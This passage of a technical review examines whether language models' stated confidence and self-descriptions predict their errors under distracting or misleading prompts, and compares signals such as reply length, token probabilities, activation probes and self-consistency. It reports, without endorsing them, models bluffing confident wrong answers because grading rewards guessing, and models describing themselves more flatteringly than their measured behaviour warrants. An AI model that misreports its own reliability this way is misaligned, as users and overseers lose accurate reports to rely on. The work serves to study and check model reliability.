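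The stored evaluation contains more information than the answer's token probabilities. Those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the evaluation as a judgement of how well the answer fits the question.

If that is right, it would help explain why a heuristic error can come with high confidence. "The bartender blended the cocktail" fits what people know about bartenders, regardless of the original sentence, so an evaluation based on fit might rate that reading highly. This is only an inference, because the experiments used clean questions and did not test misreadings.

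### Confidence as readiness to commit

Some internal measure of confidence affects what models do. In the abstention study by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and then saw them again with an option to abstain. It abstained on 56.6% of them, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. The calibrated probability of its original answer predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty did.

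The researchers then pushed Gemma 3 27B's activations along a confidence direction. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Part of this drop follows from how they built the direction. They compared questions with a large gap between the probabilities of the best answer and the abstain option to questions with a small gap, and widening that gap makes abstention less likely almost by definition. The experiment is better evidence that this direction controls the decision to abstain than that the model uses a general confidence signal.

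When the researchers told GPT-4o to answer only above a given level of confidence, it was much more cautious than the instruction required. According to their fitted model, it would abstain half the time when the threshold was 46% and its calibrated confidence was 80%. A developer who writes "answer only if you are at least 80% sure" therefore can't assume that the model will apply that threshold.

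Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models tested, even though it separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, examined this mismatch. Each model answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated

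$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{decision}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}} ,$$

which is positive when the measure predicts the model's decision better than it predicts the truth. The table gives results for four models without reasoning on two sets of questions.

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Median $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated as a phrase | 0.53–0.65 | +0.13 |
| Confidence stated as a number | 0.51–0.68 | +0.20 |
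| Calibrated token probability | 0.62–0.80 | +0.02 |

A positive $\Delta$ could arise just because the model withholds any answer whose confidence falls below some cut-off. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer, but it predicted whether the answer was correct at near chance. The same pattern appeared in four reasoning models, and in Gemma the internal directions for the decision and for correctness were again roughly orthogonal.

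This evidence suggests that a model's stated confidence mostly reflects how ready it is to commit to its answer. That helps predict what an agent will do next, but it is a poor warning of error when load makes the model settle on a wrong answer.

### Self-descriptions that fit other models

The ratings discussed so far concern a particular question or answer. People also ask models how they behave in general, for example whether they make more mistakes in some subjects than in others. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared such descriptions with measured behaviour in nine evaluations, including ones on bias, caving in to a user's objections, and accuracy in academic subjects. The models predicted how often they would show a behaviour in each of many situations. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with what a model did.

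| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own past results | 0.19 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The same questions, but about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, from the exact questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

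The models gave much the same answers when asked again, so random variation doesn't explain the weak results. But each model's answers fitted other models' behaviour about as well as its own (0.25 compared with 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models describe a generic AI assistant, probably one they learned about from text. Larger and newer models were not detectably better at describing themselves.

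The academic subjects come closest to a test of self-reported difficulty. When the models were given only a description, their predictions of where they would do well correlated only 0.06 with their results. When they were given the exact questions, the correlation was 0.43 for prompts about the model itself and 0.40 for prompts about AI agents in general. The models mostly struggled with the same subjects, so there was little self-knowledge to detect. For the same reason, another model's results would be more useful to a user than the model's own account.

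The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more flattering answer. Models reported lower rates of harmful behaviour and predicted higher scores in academic subjects for themselves than for a generic agent.

These results are compatible with models storing an evaluation of each answer. A model can compute something about the answer it has just written, but no single run of the network represents how often it fails across hundreds of situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this as one reason training models on their own records brought only narrow gains. The training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict.

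### Tests that don't ask for a self-report

A model may be able to use information about itself that it doesn't put into words. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) tested models for metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) using methods from research on animals, which can't describe their own uncertainty. In the Delegate Game, a model tried to maximise its team's score by either answering each question itself or giving it to a teammate whose record it had seen. A model with access to its own chance of success should give its teammate the questions it would get wrong.

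Many models did this to a small extent. Ackerman controlled for visible signs of difficulty, such as topic and question length, and correlated each model's decisions with whether it had answered correctly in an earlier test. The highest correlation for any model on any set of questions was 0.3. Decisions correlated somewhat more strongly with the spread of the model's earlier answer probabilities, at up to nearly 0.5. Newer models generally did better, although all of them date from 2024 or the first eight months of 2025.

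The Second Chance Game tested whether a model could anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed the model a question it had answered before but hid its earlier answer, told it that the answer had been wrong, and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model had to work out what it would have said and avoid that answer. Some models changed their answers more often than when they were told only that their earlier reply had been lost, but the effect was modest.

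Two of Ackerman's findings help explain why the abilities looked so weak. When models chose to answer in the Delegate Game, their answer differed from their earlier one nearly 30% of the time, although only the surrounding context had changed. A confidence signal measured in one context may therefore not apply in another. OpenAI's models also showed a strong bias towards answering themselves, even when the teammate was better. Ackerman suggests this bias results from their training.

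### Training pressures towards confident answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that the way developers grade models encourages guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ points on average and admitting ignorance earns none, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that admits when it is unsure.

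Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. Students bluff in exams for a similar reason, since a guess might earn a mark. Kalai and colleagues note that bluffs tend to be specific, because "September 30" can earn a mark that "sometime in autumn" would not.

A penalty changes the calculation. If each wrong answer costs $k$ points, guessing pays only when

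$$p - k(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{k}{1+k} .$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a model should answer whether its chance of being right is 90% or 50%, so load that lowers the chance from 90% to 50% gives it no reason to act differently. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, the model should answer only when its chance is above 75%, so it should abstain under load.

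This argument explains why models answer when they should abstain. It doesn't fully explain why they then state 95% confidence, because right-or-wrong grading doesn't score the stated confidence. Preference training, in which a model learns to produce the kind of reply that people or other models choose, may also contribute. If those judges tend to prefer confident replies, the model will learn to sound confident.

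The evidence for this second pressure is weaker. Miao and Ungar cite earlier work in which instruction tuning and preference training pushed stated confidence closer to the top of the scale. Their own figures show the same pattern in two of three models. Before any steering, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 45% to 52%, depending on the questions, and its instruction-tuned version stated 88%. Qwen2.5-7B's average rose from 60–67% to 88%, while Mistral 7B's hardly changed. The comparison is loose because the two versions of each model may have been given different questions. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also cites a 2023 finding that stated confidence from preference-trained models can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, so the training doesn't only do harm.

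The same paper's main experiment shows how the choice of training examples can cause the problem. The experiment trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched its success rate over ten attempts. To avoid teaching it wrong answers, the original version left out questions where the model's most common answer was wrong. That removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, and the AUROC of the model's ratings fell from 0.554 to 0.509. A later, unplanned version kept those questions and reached 0.774, but in that version the model rated almost every answer either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 points.

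### Which stages load disturbs

Few of these experiments vary load, so the evidence about where it does damage is mostly indirect.

The clearest signs of a mismatch are in how the model reads its internal state. Asking for a solution as well as a rating made Miao and Ungar's two directions oppose each other. In the Shakespeare test, Qwen3-32B rated identical reasoning more highly and stopped sooner, which would make sense if the rating reflects readiness to commit to an answer. But nobody has yet traced that effect inside the network, so the plays might have changed the stored evaluation itself rather than how the model reads it.

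It is less clear whether load weakens the underlying signal. Misleading text could leave no signal of error to detect, because a misled model's activations may resemble those of a model correctly solving a slightly different problem. A detector like the one Gupta and colleagues trained can recognise load from activations, but a model under load is not necessarily wrong.

Researchers could distinguish between these possibilities by applying a correctness probe to the same problems with and without load, and asking the model for a rating each time. If the probe still separated right answers from wrong ones under load but the ratings no longer did, the problem would be in the readout. If both got worse, the signal itself would have weakened. The probe would need to be trained on both versions, since one trained only on clean prompts could fail on loaded prompts simply because they differ from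 its training data.

Training pressures affect a model's reports before it is under load. A model that nearly always states 98 or 99, as Qwen3-32B did, can't show much change in either direction, even if the earlier stages work.

### How people judge their own effort

People also judge their own effort indirectly. According to an account that the psychologist Asher Koriat proposed in 1997, they infer how well they know something from cues, such as how familiar it is or how easily they can process it. In *Comparing Mental Effort, Difficulty, and Confidence Appraisals in Problem-Solving*, Hoch, Sidi and colleagues (2023) tested whether the ratings used in research on cognitive load also rest on cues. In three experiments, participants solved reasoning problems and rated each one for effort, difficulty or confidence. Effort and difficulty ratings followed response time more closely than confidence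 ratings did. All three predicted success, but effort was the weakest predictor, whereas in language models it often predicts success at least as well as confidence does.

Response time is usually a reasonable cue to difficulty, because people tend to do worse on problems that take them longer. But Hoch and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which it misled people. In one, participants saw the solutions to some anagrams before solving them. They solved those anagrams faster and rated them as easier, although the anagrams were no simpler. In another study, which gave participants false feedback, those told they had succeeded reported less effort than those told they had failed.

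A 1993 experiment had a setup especially similar to the misleading economics passages. Participants read a list of words before a general knowledge test, and for some questions the list included a related but wrong answer. They trusted answers that came to mind quickly, including wrong ones they had seen on the list.

Models and people make similar patterns of errors, but this doesn't show that they use the same process. A model's nearest equivalent to response time is the length of its reasoning, which under load can be a worse cue to difficulty than response time is for people. A model that judged difficulty by how much it had written would have rated the problems that followed Shakespeare text as easier.

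## Other signals of difficulty and how to combine them

A developer who can't rely on a model's self-report can still measure the length of its output, its token probabilities, its activations and whether it gives the same answer twice. Like a difficulty rating, each of these signals is useful under load only if it changes when the model becomes more likely to fail. Researchers have tried most of them only on ordinary prompts, so we often have to infer how they behave under load.

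### Reply length

Length is the easiest signal to get, because providers report token counts even for models whose reasoning they hide. In the CogniLoad follow-up, Kaiser and colleagues found that wrong answers were on average 1.23 times as long as right ones, but this ratio varied widely between models. GPT-5's wrong answers averaged 11,856 tokens and its right ones 6,370, a ratio of 1.86. The ratio was close to 1 for several weaker models and only 0.78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

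Much of this difference probably comes from which puzzles each model gets wrong. Most of GPT-5's errors were on the longest puzzles, which need long replies anyway. Qwen3-1.7B was near chance at almost every size, so its right and wrong answers came from similar puzzles, and its ratio was 0.90. Reply length mainly reflects how much work a task takes, so it predicts errors when more work leads to more errors.

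Extraneous load breaks that link, because the task stays the same. Shakespeare text shortened the models' reasoning, the misleading economics passage hardly changed the length of their replies, and distractors that resembled the question lengthened their reasoning. Accuracy fell in all three cases. Suppose a model's wrong answers to clean prompts are 1.86 times as long as its right ones, and irrelevant text then shortens all its replies by 51%, as it did for gpt-oss-120b. The average wrong answer would then be 0.91 times as long as the average right answer to a clean prompt, so a length cut-off chosen on clean prompts would miss most errors.

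Even without load, how well length separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the type of question. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran eight open models on five sets of questions, counting the reasoning and non-reasoning modes of Qwen3 as separate models. The AUROC for length was between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended maths and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. *U-Space* (2026) reports that the median wrong reasoning trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one on four benchmarks, but that the lengths overlapped too much to show whether any single answer was right.

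Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" mostly measures length again. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the count had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 when Althoubi removed the part that length explained. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found that hedging words were denser in wrong traces after controlling for length, but the result was reliable on only one of two tasks. The signal can also reverse under load, since "maybe" and "but" became rarer when text from Shakespeare preceded the problem.

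Reply length is a usable warning when tasks are open-ended, vary in how much work they take, and use the same kind of prompt the developer used to choose the cut-off. A reply that hits the token limit is a warning in any setting.

### Token probabilities

Some providers also reveal token probabilities. A developer can use these to compute the entropy of the output or the *logit margin*, the gap between the scores of the most likely token and the runner-up. If load made a model's predictions less certain, entropy would rise and the margin would shrink. Gupta and colleagues tested whether either measure could distinguish a high-load prompt from its low-load version. AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.62 for entropy and from 0.52 to 0.60 for the margin, so neither was much better than chance.

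Those figures are about detecting load, and detecting load is not the same as detecting errors. On the tart-style problems, accuracy was 89.5% with the lines in order and 55.1% with them shuffled across problems. Given an equal mix of the two, a perfect load detector would flag 81% of the wrong answers, but also 38% of the right ones. As a detector of errors, it would score

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.81 + 0.62) \approx 0.71 .$$

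If every prompt were shuffled, the signal would flag them all, so its AUROC would be 0.5. It would be just as useless for the three-word memory task, which barely changed average maths accuracy.

A signal that doesn't detect load may still detect errors. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) tracks a model's uncertainty as it reasons through maths and logic problems. Uncertainty fell over time in both correct and incorrect traces, but it differed between them at some stages, and its overall profile strongly predicted whether the final answer was correct.

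Developers can't assume that these signals always point the same way. In Althoubi's tests, the AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 within a single model, depending on the benchmark. Althoubi also fitted a formula combining six signals, in which a higher answer probability counted in favour of Qwen3-8B's answer being right when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on. Althoubi suggests that a model has already committed to an answer by the end of its reasoning, so the probability reflects how firmly it committed. Kumaran found something similar for stated confidence.

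### The Extraneous Load Score

Gupta and colleagues built their own load detector from activations and called it the *Extraneous Load Score* (ELS). They start with matched prompts, a low-load and a high-load version of the same problem. The model reads each prompt once, without writing an answer, while a program records the activations at every layer and reduces them to 30 numbers. Five of these describe how large the activations are, and eleven describe how concentrated they are, for instance whether a few large values dominate. Twelve describe how much the average activation $m_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ changes by the next layer, using measures such as

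$$d_\ell = 1 - \cos(m_\ell, m_{\ell+1}) .$$

The last two compare the activations for the context with those for the question.

A small neural network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, turns the 30 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. It learns to score the low-load version of each problem 0 and the high-load version 1. Because both versions contain the same problem, it can't succeed by learning which problems are hard. Each language model needs its own scoring network.

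The table shows how well ELS and simpler signals separated high-load from low-load prompts, measured by AUROC and averaged over five models. The scoring network was not trained on these problems. The simple probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the question.

| Kind of load | ELS | Simple probe | Prompt length | Entropy | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More problems | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
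| Second task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Shuffled lines | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Similar distractors | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Element left to infer | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because a short script could detect extra problems, a second task, or shuffled lines, since every line is numbered. The simple probe also matched ELS on those three kinds of load. ELS has a clear advantage only for similar distractors, and no signal in the table detects a missing element well.

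ELS also needs examples of each kind of load. When Gupta and colleagues left one kind out of training, AUROC on that kind averaged 0.650 and was below 0.5 for second tasks and missing elements. Adding four matched pairs raised the average to 0.850.

ELS hardly responds to intrinsic load. When Gupta and colleagues made the problems themselves harder, ELS rose by only 6.1% of its usual gap between low and high load in maths, and fell by 6.2% of that gap in analogies. This is good for a measure of presentation, but it means the score can miss errors caused by harder problems. On the analogies, it did not rise even though accuracy fell from 57.4% to 0.8%.

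A version of the score fitted to observed losses in accuracy comes closer to what a user needs. It identified the more harmful of two load settings 86.8% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the original score. But it compares kinds of prompt, and the researchers did not test whether it could identify individual wrong answers.

They did try to reduce load from inside the network. They found a direction $\hat{w}$ along which activations $h$ predict more load, and weakened it while the model read the prompt:

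$$h' = h + \alpha \langle h, \hat{w} \rangle \hat{w}, \qquad \alpha < 0 .$$

Steering raised F1 by an average of 0.42 points out of 100 across 12 combinations of model, document type and load, while steering along a random direction lowered it by 0.03. The gain is probably real, since the average has a standard error of about 0.13 if the 12 results are independent. But adding 49 random chunks to a contract question had lowered the score by an average of 26.9 points, so steering recovers very little of the loss.

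### Effort measured across layers

Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, measure something closer to intrinsic load. A transformer's prediction takes shape over many layers. The researchers take the activations at layer $k$, pass them straight through the last few layers of the network, and record how much probability the result gives to its top candidates, $C_k$. On easy tasks this confidence rises early, and on hard ones it stays low for longer. What they call cognitive effort is the total shortfall,

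$$\Omega = \sum_{k \ge i_0} (1 - C_k) ,$$

where $i_0$ is the layer at which confidence starts its steady rise. The name describes how late the prediction settles, and implies nothing about strain.

In Qwen2.5-7B, $\Omega$ was 1.78 on an easy set of coding tasks and 3.05 on a hard one. Across eight models, $\Omega$ was higher on the harder set in nearly all comparisons, although the differences were small in logic and general knowledge. Lu and colleagues chose the number of final layers that gave the largest difference between easy and hard tasks, so the reported differences are somewhat inflated.

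A low $\Omega$ can also accompany failure. Simple fine-tuning lowered the total $\Omega$ of the replies in every test, and accuracy fell in nearly all of them. On the easy maths problems, for example, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 52% to 24%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models skipped necessary work. If so, a low $\Omega$, like a short reasoning trace, may mean either that the task was easy or that the model did too little work. The experiments compare whole datasets and don't vary how a fixed task is presented, so they don't show how $\Omega$ responds to extraneous load.

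### Repeated answers

Anyone can ask a model the same question several times, though each repeat requires another reply. The usual method, *self-consistency*, returns the most common answer and treats the level of agreement as confidence. It works well when the model's errors are spread over many different answers. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over 12 wrong numbers. Each wrong number then appears only 5% of the time, so the right answer usually wins the vote. But if every error is the same wrong number, that number wins 73% of the time with 9 samples and 98% of the time with 101, so more sampling makes the result look more certain while making it more likely to be wrong.

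Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide. If a model gives $n$ wrong answers to a problem, and $n_a$ of them are the particular answer $a$, the chance that two of them match is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)} .$$

Turning on Qwen3's reasoning mode raised this chance in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509. The rise was almost as large when Althoubi used only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. With reasoning on, the model was also mostly wrong on far fewer problems, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in overall voting accuracy.

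Agreement was still the strongest single signal in Althoubi's study. For the Qwen3 models, its AUROC was between 0.918 and 0.956 on MATH-500 and between 0.805 and 0.893 on the other benchmarks. Agreement did less well on 99 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026).

| Signal | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
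|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Agreement with three extra answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

All three extra answers repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Claude's eight. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few errors. Three extra answers also allow only four levels of agreement, so there are many ties, whereas Althoubi used eight answers per problem.

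Load can make this weakness worse because every sample comes from the same prompt, so if the prompt makes a particular mistake likely, all the samples can make it. In the economics experiment, models with no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent as they became less accurate. Varying the presentation between attempts should help. Althoubi cites an earlier test in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29, so some of the agreement had come from the order of the options.

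### Checks from outside the model

The best check is a verified answer, such as a solution key, a test suite for code or a computer-checked proof. Most real tasks don't come with one, but a developer can mix in some tasks with known answers and track accuracy on them as prompts get longer or messier. This gives an error rate for each kind of prompt but doesn't show which answers to the other tasks are wrong.

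An independent solver can check individual answers. For example, a few lines of code can add up Julia's tarts without being prone to a language model's errors. A second language model is a weaker check because it may make the same mistakes as the first. The misleading economics passage hurt nearly every model's performance, so agreement between two models would be only weak evidence that their answer is right.

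The most direct test for an error caused by presentation is to give the model the same task in a clean prompt and compare the answers. On the tart-style problems, the models got 44.9% of the shuffled prompts wrong and 10.5% of the ordered ones. An error on the shuffled prompt escapes the comparison only if the model makes the same error on the ordered prompt, which can happen on at most 10.5% of problems. The comparison would therefore expose at least

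$$\frac{44.9 - 10.5}{44.9} \approx 77\%$$

of the errors, for one extra call.

The hard part is producing the clean prompt. Removing Shakespeare is easy, and a script can sort numbered lines, but deleting a misleading passage requires recognising that it is irrelevant, which the misled model failed to do. If the same model cleans its own prompt, it may repeat the mistake.

### How well readers judge the answers

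Many systems rely on a person to catch what automatic checks miss. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can do this from the model's explanation alone. In the main experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

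The models each answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly. Readers' estimates were generally too high, most clearly on the multiple-choice questions, and UC Irvine (2025) says readers "consistently overestimated" the models' reliability. Readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own token probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same answers.

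In a second experiment, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for replies that gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Readers did respond to such phrases. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's token probability, readers' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right from wrong, but readers' own answers to the questions did not become more accurate.

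These results come from old models and from readers who mostly lacked expertise in the subjects. The researchers also chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, which made the set harder than ordinary use and may explain some of the overestimation. An expert with the source documents would probably do better than these readers. But models often still give fluent explanations when load has caused an error, so a reviewer needs something to check the explanation against, such as the original contract or a solution written without seeing the model's.

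### Combining signals

Tests so far give little reason to combine several weak signals. Althoubi fitted a combination of six signals on MATH-500. On the other four benchmarks, its AUROC was on average 0.0003 lower than that of agreement alone. Althoubi also let confidence signals influence the vote in 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none significantly beat a plain majority vote. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from averaging stated confidence with agreement.

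It makes more sense to combine signals that fail for different reasons, and to give each its own job.

| Signal | What it requires | How it can fail under load |
|---|---|---|
| Reply length | Token count | Irrelevant text shortens wrong replies too |
| Entropy or logit margin | Token probabilities | Barely changes with load, and a firm commitment to a wrong answer looks like certainty |
| ELS | Activations and matched training prompts | Detects load whether or not it does harm, and misses intrinsic difficulty |
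| HyperLens | Activations | May fall if the model skips work |
| Agreement | Several replies | All samples share the same misleading prompt |
| Clean prompt | One more reply | Someone has to know what to remove |
| Human reader | A person's time | A fluent explanation hides the error |

A system could begin with checks that need no extra model calls, such as rejecting any reply that hit the token limit. If the prompt contained many documents, interleaved records or several tasks, the system could rerun each task in a cleaner prompt and send disagreements to an independent solver or an expert. It could then use stated confidence and agreement to choose which of the remaining answers a person reviews first. This order is based on how the signals fail. The studies test its parts separately, so the benefit of the whole sequence is unknown.

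### How to validate a self-report

Developers should not base any decision on a model's self-reported difficulty until the reports have passed a test on their own tasks. To run the test, they keep the task fixed, vary the load, and measure accuracy and self-reported difficulty together.

1. Collect tasks with verified answers, and inspect the apparent errors by hand. When Meyer and colleagues did this, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9%. A right answer that the key marks as wrong looks just like overconfidence.
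2. Write a clean version of each task and one version for every kind of load the system is likely to meet. Confirm that the correct answer stays the same. Include a change that should do no harm, to measure false alarms.
3. Run each version several times in fresh conversations, and always ask for the report in the same words. Meyer and colleagues found that equivalent wordings moved 4% to 9% of answers across an 80% threshold.
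4. Compare the change in the report with the change in accuracy.
5. Calculate AUROC separately for the clean and the loaded prompts. A pooled figure can look good just because the model reports less confidence on every loaded prompt.
6. Choose a threshold on half of the tasks and test it on the other half, with all versions of a task in the same half.

For stated confidence, one number can sum up the fourth step. If $\bar{p}$ is average accuracy and $\bar{c}$ is average confidence,

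$$R = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{clean}} - \bar{c}_{\text{loaded}}}{\bar{p}_{\text{clean}} - \bar{p}_{\text{loaded}}} .$$

An $R$ of 1 means that confidence fell as much as accuracy, 0 means that confidence didn't change, and a negative value means that it rose as accuracy fell. If shuffling lowered accuracy by 34.4 points and confidence by 3, $R$ would be about 0.09. When load doesn't lower accuracy, reported confidence should stay the same, and the ratio isn't useful because its denominator is close to zero.

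The number of tasks matters more than the number of repeats. If the change in confidence has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of 5 points requires about $(2.8 \times 20 / 5)^2 \approx 125$ tasks. Estimating AUROC also requires enough wrong answers, and the eight or nine per model in the trivia study are too few for a firm conclusion. Reply length is worth recording in the same runs, because a self-report is worth asking for only if it predicts errors better than a token count does.

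The result applies to one model and one prompt format. When Althoubi fitted a combination of signals to Gemma 3 and applied it to Olmo 3, the calibration error was 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a combination fitted to Olmo 3. Putting the CogLoadBench prompts into JSON lowered the average AUROC of ELS from 0.902 to 0.866. A developer who changes the model or the prompt template should therefore repeat the test before relying on the old threshold.
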